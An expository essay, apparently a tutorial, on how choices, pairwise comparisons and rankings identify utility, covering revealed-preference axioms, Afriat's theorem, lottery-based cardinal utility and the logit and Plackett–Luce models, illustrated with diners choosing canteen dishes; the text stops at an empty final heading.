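# Choices and Rankings as Evidence of Human Preferences: What Each Reveals About Utility

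## Choices, comparisons, rankings and utility

Researchers usually study people's preferences using one of three kinds of record: which option a person selected from a set, which of two options she preferred, or how she ranked several options from best to worst. From these records they try to estimate a utility, a number for each option that is higher the more she prefers it. Economists use utilities to forecast demand and compare public policies, psychologists use them to measure attitudes, and machine-learning researchers use them to recommend films and to train language models on human feedback. How much of the utility researchers can recover depends on the kind of record and on what they assume about how people come to their answers.

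### Four meals

Suppose a canteen serves curry, pasta, soup and salad, and Ines likes them in that order. She notices every dish and never makes a mistake.

The menu is the set of options she selects from. On Monday the menu has all four dishes and she takes the curry. Choice data record both the option a person selected and the menu she selected it from. Without the menu, the record is nearly worthless, because someone who takes curry when the only alternative is salad may like pasta far more.

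A pairwise comparison shows which of two options Ines prefers. It has the same form as a choice from a menu of two. Four dishes make six pairs (n options make n(n−1)/2), but if an analyst assumes Ines is consistent, her preferences for curry over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over salad imply the other three.

A ranking is an ordering of three or more options from best to worst. A full ranking covers every option under study, and a partial ranking orders only some of them. What a partial ranking implies about the missing options depends on what the question asked. If a questionnaire asks Ines for her top two of curry, pasta, soup and salad, and she names curry and then pasta, the analyst knows that she ranks soup and salad below pasta but not which of those two she prefers. If the questionnaire asks her to rank only curry, pasta and soup, salad could belong anywhere in her ranking.

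Real data often mix these forms because people cannot rank options they do not know. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) opens with an example of four friends choosing one of four restaurants. One friend ranks all four, another gives only a top two, a third ranks the three they know, and the last also knows three but can only name a favourite among them.

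The number of preference orders each record leaves open gives a rough sense of how much information it contains. Ignoring ties, four dishes can be ranked in 24 ways.

| What Ines does | Record | Orders still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two dishes | curry over pasta | 12 |
| Selects from three dishes | curry, from curry, pasta and soup | 8 |
| Selects from all four | curry, from the whole menu | 6 |
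| Ranks three dishes | curry, pasta, soup | 4 |
| Names her top two of four, in order | curry, pasta | 2 |
| Ranks all four | curry, pasta, soup, salad | 1 |

These counts are for a single record. If the canteen runs out of curry on Tuesday and Ines takes pasta, then runs out of both on Wednesday and she takes soup, her three choices together give the same order as one full ranking, provided her tastes did not change from Monday to Wednesday.

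### Preference relations and utility functions

Ines's answers reflect a preference relation, which specifies for every pair of options whether she prefers one of them or is indifferent. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, require strict preference to be asymmetric and negatively transitive. Asymmetry means that if Ines prefers curry to pasta, she does not also prefer pasta to curry. Negative transitivity means that if curry is not better than pasta, and pasta is not better than soup, then curry is not better than soup. One option is weakly preferred to another, or "at least as good as" it, whenever the other is not strictly preferred. Weak preference is therefore complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if curry is at least as good as pasta and pasta is at least as good as soup, curry is at least as good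 as soup).

Actual people's preferences may be neither complete nor transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of someone choosing among five objects who knows which she likes best and has no need to make up her mind about the other four. If asked for a full ranking, she will probably produce one, but the lower part of it may not have existed before the question. A standard counterexample to transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them at every step, yet prefers one end of the row to the other.

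A person may choose an option without strictly preferring it. If Ines had been indifferent between curry and pasta, she would still have had to put something on her tray. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, therefore infer from an observed choice only that a rational, fully informed person weakly prefers the selected option to everything else on the menu. The choice does not reveal how the person ranks the other options.

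A utility function u represents a preference relation if u(x) > u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. With finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if strict preference has the two properties above. Under this definition, utility need not be an amount of pleasure, although economists once understood it that way. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that there was no accurate way to measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to the order of people's preferences.

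Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to define preference through choice, without reference to mental states. The economic study of choice data known as revealed preference grew from this proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists kept the methods but did not adopt his radical redefinition of preference.

The scientific study of pairwise comparisons is older and comes from psychology. In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* extended a method that psychologists used for lifted weights and shades of grey to qualities like the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings. An observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and Thurstone used the proportions of those judgments to space the items along a scale. He then applied the method to likes and dislikes in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*,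 calling this a "rather severe test" of his law, which ideally applies to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times.

### Order and gaps

Ines's brother Tomás ranks the dishes just as she does. Give the two of them these utilities:

| | Ines | Tomás |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 10 |
| Pasta | 9 | 3 |
| Soup | 2 | 2 |
| Salad | 0 | 0 |

Both would choose curry from the full menu and pasta if curry ran out. They would also make the same choice from each of the six pairs and rank the dishes identically. But for Ines pasta is almost as good as curry, and for Tomás it is barely better than soup.

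Ordinal information gives only the order of the options, while cardinal information also gives the relative size of the gaps between them. Any increasing transformation g of the utilities preserves this order, because u(x) > u(y) exactly when g(u(x)) > g(u(y)), and some such g turns Ines's column into her brother's. The relative gaps stay the same only if g adds a constant to every number, multiplies every number by the same positive constant, or does both. The gap between curry and pasta divided by the gap between pasta and soup is 1/7 for Ines and 7 for Tomás, so changing the zero point or unit cannot turn one column into the other.

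The difference between Ines and Tomás is more than an arbitrary choice of numbers if it could affect what they choose. Suppose each is offered either a plate of pasta for certain or a coin flip between curry and salad, and both judge gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The coin flip is worth 5 to each of them. Ines takes the pasta, which is worth 9 to her, and Tomás takes the coin flip, because the pasta is worth only 3 to him. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, based the measurement of cardinal utility on preferences between gambles like these. Someone who doubts that people weigh gambles this way therefore has reason to doubt the resulting gaps in utility too.

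Some uses of utility require knowing how much better one option is than another, which even a reliable ranking does not show. Health economists value states of health on a scale called the quality-adjusted life year, where being dead is 0 and perfect health is 1, and a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 must count as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. As Manski and Mullahy describe, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses average valuations of this kind when it assesses new treatments.

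### What unlimited data would settle

Economists and statisticians use the term identification for the question of whether an analyst could tell Ines from Tomás by watching them for longer, and they answer it before asking how to estimate anything. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) counts more than two dozen terms for types of identification and finds that they all concern whether a quantity is uniquely determined by what unlimited data of a given type would reveal.

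Given a kind of data, including which menus or questions come up, and a model of how utility produces answers, each candidate utility u implies a probability distribution P_u over the possible records. Two candidates u and v are observationally equivalent if P_u = P_v, in which case no amount of that data can distinguish them. The data identify the utility if no two different candidates are observationally equivalent.

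Ines and Tomás are such a pair. Neither makes errors, so their utilities both assign probability one to the same answer to every question about the dishes, and observing more lunches would not help tell those utilities apart. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call a function of the unknowns identifiable when it has the same value for all observationally equivalent candidates. Every utility that fits Ines's full ranking puts the dishes in the same order, but the gaps between dishes can differ, so the order is identifiable and the gaps are not.

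Whether we can distinguish between utility functions that rank the options identically can depend on the kind of data and the model. Questions about gambles distinguish between them, and random error can too. In a random utility model, each answer maximises a utility that varies by chance, so how often someone prefers pasta to curry may carry information about the size of the utility gap between the two dishes.

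Identification can also be partial. Suppose the canteen offers all four dishes every day and never runs out of any. From its records, an analyst can learn that Ines likes curry best, but can never learn how she ranks the other three dishes. Six rankings of the four dishes therefore remain possible, and Lewbel calls these the identified set. The set is informative, and the analyst would go wrong only by reporting one of the six as a finding.

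This also resolves an apparent disagreement about Samuelson. Lewbel lists revealed preference theory among the identification results of economics, which shows that under certain conditions a consumer's demand functions identify her indifference curves (the sets of bundles of goods that she finds equally good). Manski and Mullahy hold that real choices are a poor guide to preferences, and credit Samuelson with seeing why. I think both claims are right in the economists' own terms, because the theorem assumes we know what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, while a purchase history covers only the combinations that arose.

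Collecting more records solves the problem of a small sample, but not the problem of a canteen that never varies its menu. Suppose Ines wavers, and chooses curry over pasta on 60% of days. Over ten days, there is a 37% chance that she chooses curry on five days or fewer, so an analyst could easily get her favourite wrong. Over a thousand days, the chance that curry fails to win a majority is negligible.

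The same framework defines when one kind of data is more informative than another. Rankings are at least as informative as choices if an analyst who knows a person's ranking, and nothing else about them, can work out what the choice record would have been. An analyst can use Ines's full ranking to work out her selection from any menu, her verdict on any pair and her top two, so the ranking identifies everything those records identify. Her choice from the full menu does not determine her ranking, because it leaves the other three dishes unordered. Zhao and Xia build the same relation into their statistical model, which generates a complete ranking and then keeps only the part that matches the form of the question.

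Some kinds of data are not comparable under this definition. A choice from all four dishes and a ranking of pasta, soup and salad each contain information that the other lacks. Inferring a choice from a ranking also assumes that Ines would choose the dish she ranks highest among those on each menu. This assumption about her behaviour could be false. If it holds, then for one person who makes no errors, comparisons of every pair identify exactly what a full ranking does, so the ranking's only advantage is that it takes fewer questions. Its advantage can be larger for a population whose members differ.

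### Real decisions and survey answers

So far "choice" has meant a form of data, a selection from a menu rather than a ranking. Many economists also use the word for a source of data, a real decision rather than a survey answer. The two distinctions are independent. Ines can select curry at the counter or tick "curry" on a questionnaire about what she would eat. She can rank candidates on an election ballot or rank dishes for a market researcher. Economists call preferences "revealed" when the source is a real decision and "stated" when it is an answer to a hypothetical question, so a "stated choice" is a hypothetical selection.

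*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) observes that real decisions reflect what people do, but that hidden traits often drive both the decision and the circumstances in which a person makes it. Surveys let a researcher vary the circumstances at will and ask about policies that no one has tried, but they are subject to hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they will do and what they then do.

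Economists long treated that bias as disqualifying, and attitudes have shifted only recently. Manski and Mullahy now think stated choices are the more promising way to learn a population's preferences, since researchers can ask about options beyond those people happen to face. They warn that survey scenarios usually leave out information people would have when deciding for real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of a survey answer, either as one more piece of behaviour or as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. On the second reading, surveys can reveal preferences that decisions can't, because people have preferences over things they can never select, such as which lottery prize to win.

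What people say they would do and what they actually do can give different estimates of how health affects retirement. In 2016 the US Health and Retirement Study asked some respondents under 65 for the percentage chance that they would be working in two years under different hypothetical states of health. In 2018 it recorded their actual health and whether they worked. From the stated chances, Méango and colleagues estimate that poor health raises the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people did are smaller, and the effect is larger for those aged 50 to 59 than for those close to retirement age.

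The survey answers were still useful. Even if both exaggerate, a job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of accepting every job offered differs from one who reports 90% when the wage is high and 10% otherwise. The researchers used such patterns to adjust for hidden differences between people, and the adjusted estimates stayed close to those from actual decisions. The method assumes that the stated chances capture the hidden differences that matter. If they do, hypothetical bias was a bigger problem in this case than those differences.

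## What consistent, error-free answers reveal

Ines's preferences are the easiest kind to learn because she has one fixed ranking of the dishes and always follows it. Even so, how much of that ranking an analyst can recover depends on the menus she faces.

### Counting comparisons

Assuming no ties, if Ines selects curry from a menu of n dishes, her choice shows that she prefers curry to each of the other n−1, but not how she ranks the others. A full ranking shows which dish she prefers in each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs. With ten dishes, the choice gives 9 comparisons and the ranking gives 45.

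Repeated selections can reveal Ines's full ranking if each dish leaves the menu once she has selected it, as happened when the canteen ran out of curry and then of pasta. Her first selection reveals n−1 comparisons, her second n−2, and her last, from two dishes, reveals 1, for a total of n(n−1)/2. The order in which the dishes leave the menu is her ranking. Ten dishes take nine selections. Pairwise comparisons would take at least 22 to guarantee the full ranking, because each has only two possible answers and ten dishes have about 3.6 million possible rankings.

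### Menus of a fixed size

Search engines and online shops often show the same number of options every time. Suppose the analyst sees what Ines selects from every possible menu of exactly k of the n dishes. The analyst can then recover her whole ranking except for the order of the k−1 dishes she likes least.

Every menu has k dishes, so it includes at least one from outside Ines's k−1 lowest-ranked dishes. She ranks that dish above everything in the bottom group, so she never selects from the group, and reordering the dishes within it would not change any of her selections.

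Ines's choices reveal her preference between the dishes in every other pair. If a dish x is outside the bottom group, at least k−1 dishes rank below it. So for any dish y that she likes less than x, some menu consists of x, y and k−2 other dishes that rank below x. She chooses x from that menu, which reveals that she prefers x to y.

With ten dishes and menus of four, the analyst learns the order of the top seven and is left with six possible orders for the bottom three. With menus of two, the bottom group is a single dish, so the analyst learns the full order. With one menu of all ten, the analyst learns only the favourite.

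In *Comparison-Based Choices*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017) use the never-selected options to get pairwise comparisons from larger menus. Ines first chooses from any k dishes, and after each selection a dish she has not yet seen replaces the one she selected. After n−k+1 selections every dish has appeared, and the k−1 still unselected are the bottom group. Each later menu includes k−2 dishes from that group, so her choice between the other two works as a pairwise comparison. The total number of questions grows only as n log n, as it does for ordinary sorting.

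Their method also covers people who always take, say, the middle of three options ordered by something like price. But it can't distinguish someone who always takes the best dish by one ranking from someone who always takes the worst dish by the reverse ranking, because both make the same selections. The analyst must therefore assume that Ines selects what she likes, rather than infer it from her choices.

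### Testing for consistency

The analyst has also assumed that Ines is consistent, but choices can contradict that assumption. In the tests of consistency, C(A) denotes the options that a person selects from menu A. For now, C(A) may contain more than one option.

- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if x and y are both on menus A and B, and the person selects x from A and y from B, then she also selects x from B. For someone who selects one option at a time, this means that if she ever takes x when y is available, she never takes y when x is available.
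- The strong axiom: no chain of selections, the first option over the second, the second over the third and so on, leads back to its start.
- Amartya Sen's condition alpha: an option selected from a large menu is also selected from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Sen's condition beta: if a person selects both x and y from a menu and the menu then grows, she selects both of them from the larger menu or neither.

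In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean shows that alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom. He also proves that, when the data cover every menu from a finite set, alpha and beta both hold exactly when some utility function explains the choices, meaning that C(A) always consists of the options on menu A with the highest utility. To prove this, he infers a preference from the two-option menus, shows that it is complete and transitive, and then shows that it explains the choices from larger menus.

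| Menu | Ines | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, pasta | curry | pasta | curry and pasta |
| Pasta, soup | pasta | pasta | pasta |
| Curry, soup | curry | curry | curry |
| Curry, pasta, soup | curry | curry | curry |

Ines satisfies both alpha and beta. Bruno chooses curry from the full menu but pasta when soup is removed, which violates alpha. Carla satisfies alpha but violates beta, because she finds curry and pasta equally acceptable when they are the only options but accepts only curry when soup is added. No utility function fits Bruno's or Carla's choices.

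The strong axiom matters when some menus are missing. Suppose an analyst sees only that a diner chooses curry over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over curry. These choices satisfy the weak axiom because no two of the menus share two dishes, but they violate the strong axiom because they form a cycle. If the diner then chooses from all three dishes, any choice will contradict one of her earlier ones. This is why the theorem needs what Gray, in *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, calls an exhaustive search of all choice situations.

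Dean cautions that someone may satisfy the axioms without consulting anything like a utility. Sen's examples show that violating the axioms is not always a mistake, because the menu itself can give a person a reason to choose differently.

### Purchases under a budget

A shopper's menu is every basket of goods she can afford, and it changes with prices and income. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys what purchases can reveal. If a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more, x is at least as good for her as y.

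That inference alone rules out no pattern of choices, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything. Economists therefore assume that every basket has a slightly better one close to it, such as one with a little more of everything. If y cost strictly less than x, the shopper could have afforded a slightly better basket than y but still chose x, so she must strictly prefer x to y.

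Suppose Ines buys rice and lentils in two different weeks.

| | Price per kilo (rice, lentils) | Kilos bought (rice, lentils) | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1, £2 | 6, 2 | £10 | £20 |
| Week 2 | £2, £1 | 4, 8 | £16 | £14 |

In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and had £2 left, so she prefers the second. She couldn't afford the second basket in week 1, so her choice that week doesn't contradict this. If she had instead bought 2 kilos of rice and 4 of lentils in week 1, and 4 of rice and 2 of lentils in week 2, she would have spent £10 each week when the other basket cost £8. Her choices would then imply that she strictly prefers each basket to the other, which is a contradiction.

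The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids such cycles of any length. It allows chains of purchases in which each basket is at least as good as the next, provided that the last is not strictly better than the first. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, establishes that for any finite list of purchases the following are equivalent:

1. Some preference with the "always a slightly better basket" property explains every purchase.
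2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each per purchase, such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t. Here x_t is the basket, p_t is the list of prices, and p_t·x is what basket x costs at those prices.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

The third statement makes the theorem practical, because a computer can check the inequalities by linear programming. For Ines's two weeks, if both λs are 1 and u_1 is 0, the inequalities require only that u_2 lie between 2 and 10. If u_2 is 5, the utility of r kilos of rice and l kilos of lentils can be the smaller of r + 2l − 10 and 5 + (2r + l − 16). Any basket Ines could afford in week 1 satisfies r + 2l ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 0, the utility of the basket she bought. Similarly, any basket she could afford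 in week 2 has a utility of at most 5, the utility of the basket she bought that week.

The step from the first statement to the fourth is more surprising. Concavity means, roughly, diminishing returns, so the utility of a blend of two baskets is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that concavity adds nothing testable, because if any preference of the assumed kind explains a list of purchases, a concave utility does too. The purchases also don't determine whether u_2 should be 3 or 9. The strong axiom is the right test for purchases if the shopper is assumed to have exactly one best basket under every budget.

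### Ties and incomparable options

If Ines chooses curry over pasta once, we learn only that she weakly prefers it, so she may be indifferent between the two. With shopping data, we can rule out indifference only if we assume that any money left over could have bought something better. An experimenter can use money in a similar way by taking 10p off the price of the pasta. If Ines still chooses curry, she was not indifferent, provided she cares about 10p.

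Another remedy is to let people select as many options as they like, but the analyst must then decide what it means when someone selects two. Benavoli and Azzimonti distinguish two readings. On the traditional one, the person is indifferent between the two. On the more general one, she may find them incomparable, and have selected them only because she prefers no other option on the menu to either.

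Diego judges dishes by taste and by how healthy they are. The numbers below only give the order on each criterion.

| | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 4 | 1 |
| Pasta | 3 | 3 |
| Soup | 2 | 2 |
| Salad | 1 | 4 |

Suppose a diner rejects a dish only when another dish is both tastier and healthier. From the full menu, he selects curry, pasta and salad, and rejects soup because pasta beats it on taste and health. The record of his choices shows that he rejected soup, but not which dish led him to reject it.

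Diego's choices from pairs show why the dishes he selects together are not tied. He selects both dishes when curry is paired with soup or pasta, but only pasta when the pair is pasta and soup. If curry tied with both pasta and soup, then pasta and soup would also tie, because indifference that comes from a single utility is transitive, whereas incomparability need not be. Diego also violates beta, because he selects both curry and soup when they are the only options, but of those two he selects only curry when pasta is added.

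Diego's choices still follow rules. Benavoli and Azzimonti report a theorem by Hervé Moulin that a person's choices fit some set of strict preferences, used the way Diego uses his two criteria, exactly when three conditions hold. The first is alpha, which they call Chernoff. The second, Expansion, requires that an option selected from each of two menus is also selected from the two menus combined. The third, Aizerman, requires that removing rejected options from a menu never adds to what the person selects.

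A less patient Diego might select only the dishes that rank first on at least one criterion. From the full menu, he would select curry and salad. He would still select pasta from curry and pasta, where it is the healthier, and from pasta and salad, where it is the tastier, but not from all three, which violates Expansion. Such choices are called pseudo-rational, and Moulin's theorem for them drops Expansion but keeps the other two conditions.

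In both cases the analyst is looking for several utilities, and forcing Diego to choose a single plate would hide them. He might choose curry over pasta one day and pasta over curry the next, and seem to be making mistakes.

### From finitely many answers to a preference

Ines can compare every pair of four dishes in a few minutes, but nobody can compare every pair of shopping baskets, so the analyst has to infer the missing comparisons. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) study when the inferred preference approaches the true one as the person answers more questions. The person in their model sees two options at a time and must choose exactly one.

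As a person answers more questions, any preferences the analyst picks that fit the answers so far will converge to the person's own preference, provided that it is among the candidates the analyst considers and three other conditions hold. First, the questions must use options that come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and every pair of these options must eventually come up. Second, every candidate preference must be locally strict: wherever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. Third, the set of candidates must be closed, so that a sequence of candidates cannot approach a preference that is not itself a candidate. The result also depends on technical requirements on the set of options and on continuity.

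Because selection is forced, each answer shows only a weak preference. Local strictness makes up for this by preventing ties from spreading over a whole region of options, so questions about neighbouring options eventually break them.

Chambers and colleagues give an example to show why closedness matters. Someone prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and no question includes 0 itself. The analyst fits a utility function that equals 1 at 0, falls to 0 just to the right, and then rises steadily back to 1. As long as the drop happens before the smallest number asked about, the function fits every answer. With more questions the drop moves left but never disappears, and in the limit the analyst concludes that 0 is at least as good as every other number.

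*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, proves that whatever continuous preference a person has over baskets within fixed limits, an analyst's fitted preferences can match every answer at every stage and still converge to total indifference. Assuming that more is better prevents this, because the fitted preferences can no longer fluctuate freely between the baskets in the questions.

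Utilities are harder to recover than preferences. Suppose the analyst knows Ines's ranking from the start, and after the k-th question reports each dish's utility as 5 + u/k, where u is its original utility of 10, 9, 2 or 0. Every report ranks the dishes correctly, but as k grows, all four utilities approach 5, as if Ines did not care what she ate. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives a similar example in which the analyst even holds the overall size of the utilities fixed. For gambles over money, the paper shows that under standard assumptions about gambles, the utilities converge whenever the preferences do if the person prefers more money and the analyst sets the utility of the smallest amount to 0 and of the largest to 1.

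### Order without gaps

Fixing two values would not do the same for sure options. Ines and Tomás agree on the values for curry and salad, yet no choice or ranking among the dishes distinguishes them. Dean points out that it makes sense to test whether a person maximises utility, but not whether one snack has twice the utility of another. Error-free choices and rankings among sure options identify only the order of those options.

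Comparisons don't show how much better one answer is than another, which matters when one decision has to serve several situations. Companies train language models partly on people's verdicts about which of two responses is better. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers what such training could achieve if those verdicts were unlimited and free of error. In the paper's simplest case, a model has three ways of answering and must use the same one for three queries. Suppose the first way scores 1, 1 and 0, the second scores 0, 0 and 1, and the third always ranks second. If the third scores 0.9 each time, its total of 2.7 is the highest. If it scores 0.1 each time, its total of 0.3 is the lowest. Every comparison has the same result in both cases, so the verdicts can't show whether the third way is the best choice or the worst.

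Their general theorem covers any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons. For some utility, the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of ways of answering. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result: no method that uses only such comparisons can always pick the most preferred of the available models. Neither result affects the choice of a response to a single query, because knowing the order of the responses is enough for that.

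### Utility from lotteries

Choices between lotteries can supply the gaps. A lottery here is a list of dishes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, in its usual modern form, rests on four axioms about a person's preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness and transitivity: her weak preference has the same two properties for lotteries as it has for dishes.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good for her as M.
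- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two she prefers. If Ines prefers pasta to soup, she prefers a coin flip between pasta and salad to a coin flip between soup and salad.

Suppose a diner's favourite dish, curry, has a utility of 1 and her least favourite, salad, has a utility of 0. She chooses between pasta for certain and a gamble that gives her curry with probability p and salad otherwise. She takes the pasta when p is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, but takes the gamble when p is 0.9375. Her point of indifference therefore lies between 0.875 and 0.9375, and each further question halves that interval without her ever having to report a tie. If the point turns out to be 0.9 for pasta and, by the same method, 0.2 for soup, then pasta has a utility of 0.9 and soup has a utility of 0.2.

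Independence extends these numbers to every other lottery. A coin flip between pasta and soup must be as good for Ines as the same flip with each dish replaced by its equivalent gamble. The second flip gives her a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 chance of curry, and salad otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of curry, which equals the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

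Only the values for curry and salad were arbitrary. Setting them to 10 and 0 gives her earlier utilities of 9 for pasta and 2 for soup. Any other pair with a higher value for curry changes only the origin and unit of the scale. Her answers to the same questions also distinguish her from Tomás, who is indifferent at 0.3 for pasta. Chambers and colleagues report in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that preferences of this kind also meet the conditions for convergence, as long as the person is not indifferent between all lotteries.

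An old objection to these numbers is that they may not measure how much Ines likes her lunch. She may have insisted on a 90% chance of curry because pasta is nearly as good, or because she hates gambling. Suppose her enjoyment of a dish is a real quantity, with curry at 1, pasta at 0.81, soup at 0.04 and salad at 0, and that she is cautious and so values a gamble by the average of the square roots of enjoyment. The square roots are 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, so her choices between lotteries would be the same as before. An analyst who took the recovered utilities for enjoyment would then overstate how close pasta comes to curry.

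Economists often accept this and treat the utility as a description of the person's attitude to risk, as *Recovering Utility* does. Whether caution or enjoyment produced the 0.9 makes no difference to predicting which gambles Ines will take, but it matters to someone who wants to know how much good an outcome does. Health economists sometimes value an illness by asking patients what risk of death they would accept in exchange for a cure. If two patients suffer equally from the same illness, the more cautious one will accept less risk, so the method will rate her health as better.

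## How random error makes utility differences measurable

Ines and Tomás rank the dishes identically, but their choices would differ if they sometimes wavered. Ines likes pasta almost as much as curry, so a passing whim could be enough to make her choose pasta. Tomás would need a much stronger whim because he likes curry far more. To estimate these utility gaps from how often each of them chooses pasta over curry, an analyst needs a model of the random error in their choices.

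### From error to choice probabilities

Elif, another regular at the canteen, has a utility of 2 for curry, 1 for pasta and 0 for soup. Each time she chooses, passing influences such as her mood add a random error to each utility, and she takes the dish with the highest total. Thurstone's model of comparisons has this form, with normally distributed errors. The logit model has independent errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. The probability of an error of at most x in this distribution is exp(−e^(−x)).

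Holman and Marley showed that Gumbel errors lead to a simple formula for the choice probabilities. The proof that Yellott (1977) gives in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* amounts to a race between bells:

1. Write each dish's error as −log Y. If the error has a Gumbel distribution, Y has an exponential distribution, which means that it exceeds any positive number y with probability e^(−y).
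2. Write v for e^u. A dish's total, u − log Y, equals log(v/Y), so the dish with the highest total is the one with the smallest Y/v.
3. Treat Y/v as the time until a bell rings for that dish, so that Elif takes the dish whose bell rings first. A bell is still silent at time t with probability e^(−vt).
4. Curry's bell rings at time t with density v_c e^(−v_c t), and the bells for pasta and soup are both still silent with probability e^(−(v_p + v_s)t). Multiplying these and integrating over all t gives v_c/(v_c + v_p + v_s).

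The probability that a person chooses an option is therefore its e^u divided by the sum of e^u over the menu. Elif's utilities are 2 for curry, 1 for pasta and 0 for soup, so the values of e^u are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. She chooses curry with probability 0.665, pasta with 0.245 and soup with 0.090.

On a menu of two, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring x to y is 1/(1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))). The log odds of preferring x to y therefore equal the difference between their utilities. Suppose Elif prefers curry to pasta with probability 0.731, pasta to soup with the same probability, and curry to soup with probability 0.881. The odds of curry against pasta are 0.731/0.269, or 2.72. The natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, so curry's utility is 1 higher than pasta's.

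In *Logit*, Train (2012) attributes the logit model's popularity to its explicit formula for choice probabilities. With normal errors, choices between two options also have an explicit formula, but *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes that choices from larger menus have one only in special cases.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 without mentioning errors. He started from an assumption about choice probabilities. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states that the probability of choosing an option from a large menu equals the probability of choosing something in a smaller menu that contains the option, times the probability of choosing the option from the smaller menu alone. Elif chooses either curry or pasta from the full menu with probability 0.910, and she chooses curry from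 those two with probability 0.731. The product, 0.665, is her probability of choosing curry from the full menu. Luce proved that if both options in every pair have positive probability, this assumption holds exactly when the logit formula does.

The axiom is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of curry against pasta are 2.72 whether or not soup is available, because the sum over the menu cancels when we divide one probability by the other. This is a strong restriction. If the canteen puts out a second, identical pot of curry, the formula treats it as a new dish, and the probability that Elif eats curry rises from 67% to 80%.

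Yellott found a weaker assumption that still leads to the logit model. It seems reasonable that if someone is choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, adding the same number of copies of each to the menu should not change her probability of having coffee. Among models in which independent errors from one distribution are added to the utilities, only those with Gumbel errors always satisfy this condition.

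Lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, justify the Gumbel distribution differently, as an approximation to the distribution of the largest of many independent random influences. It would fit Elif's error if the strongest influence of the day determined that error. If many small influences add up instead, the central limit theorem supports the normal distribution that Thurstone assumed.

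### Rankings as repeated choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends the logit formula to rankings. Elif chooses her favourite from all three dishes and then her favourite of the remaining two, so she ranks them curry, pasta, soup with probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Curry, pasta, soup | 0.486 |
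| Pasta, curry, soup | 0.216 |
| Curry, soup, pasta | 0.179 |
| Soup, curry, pasta | 0.066 |
| Pasta, soup, curry | 0.029 |
| Soup, pasta, curry | 0.024 |

The probabilities are the same if Elif instead has one set of errors and sorts the dishes by their totals. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the first bell has rung, the remaining wait for each of the others has the same distribution as it had at the start.

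Sorting and repeated choosing agree in this way only under the logit model. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) shows that when a person's rankings and choices come from the same random utilities, her rankings behave like a series of independent choices if and only if Luce's axiom holds.

Another difficulty is that the probability of a ranking can depend on whether the person starts with the best or the worst option. Suppose Elif picks her least favourite dish first, following the same model with the signs of the utilities reversed. The probability that she ranks curry best, soup second and pasta last is then 0.216 instead of 0.179. Block and Marschak proved that the two directions can give every ranking the same probability only if the person is indifferent between all the options. Yellott reports from a computer search that the discrepancy for three options never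 exceeds 0.05, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

### What the three kinds of data identify

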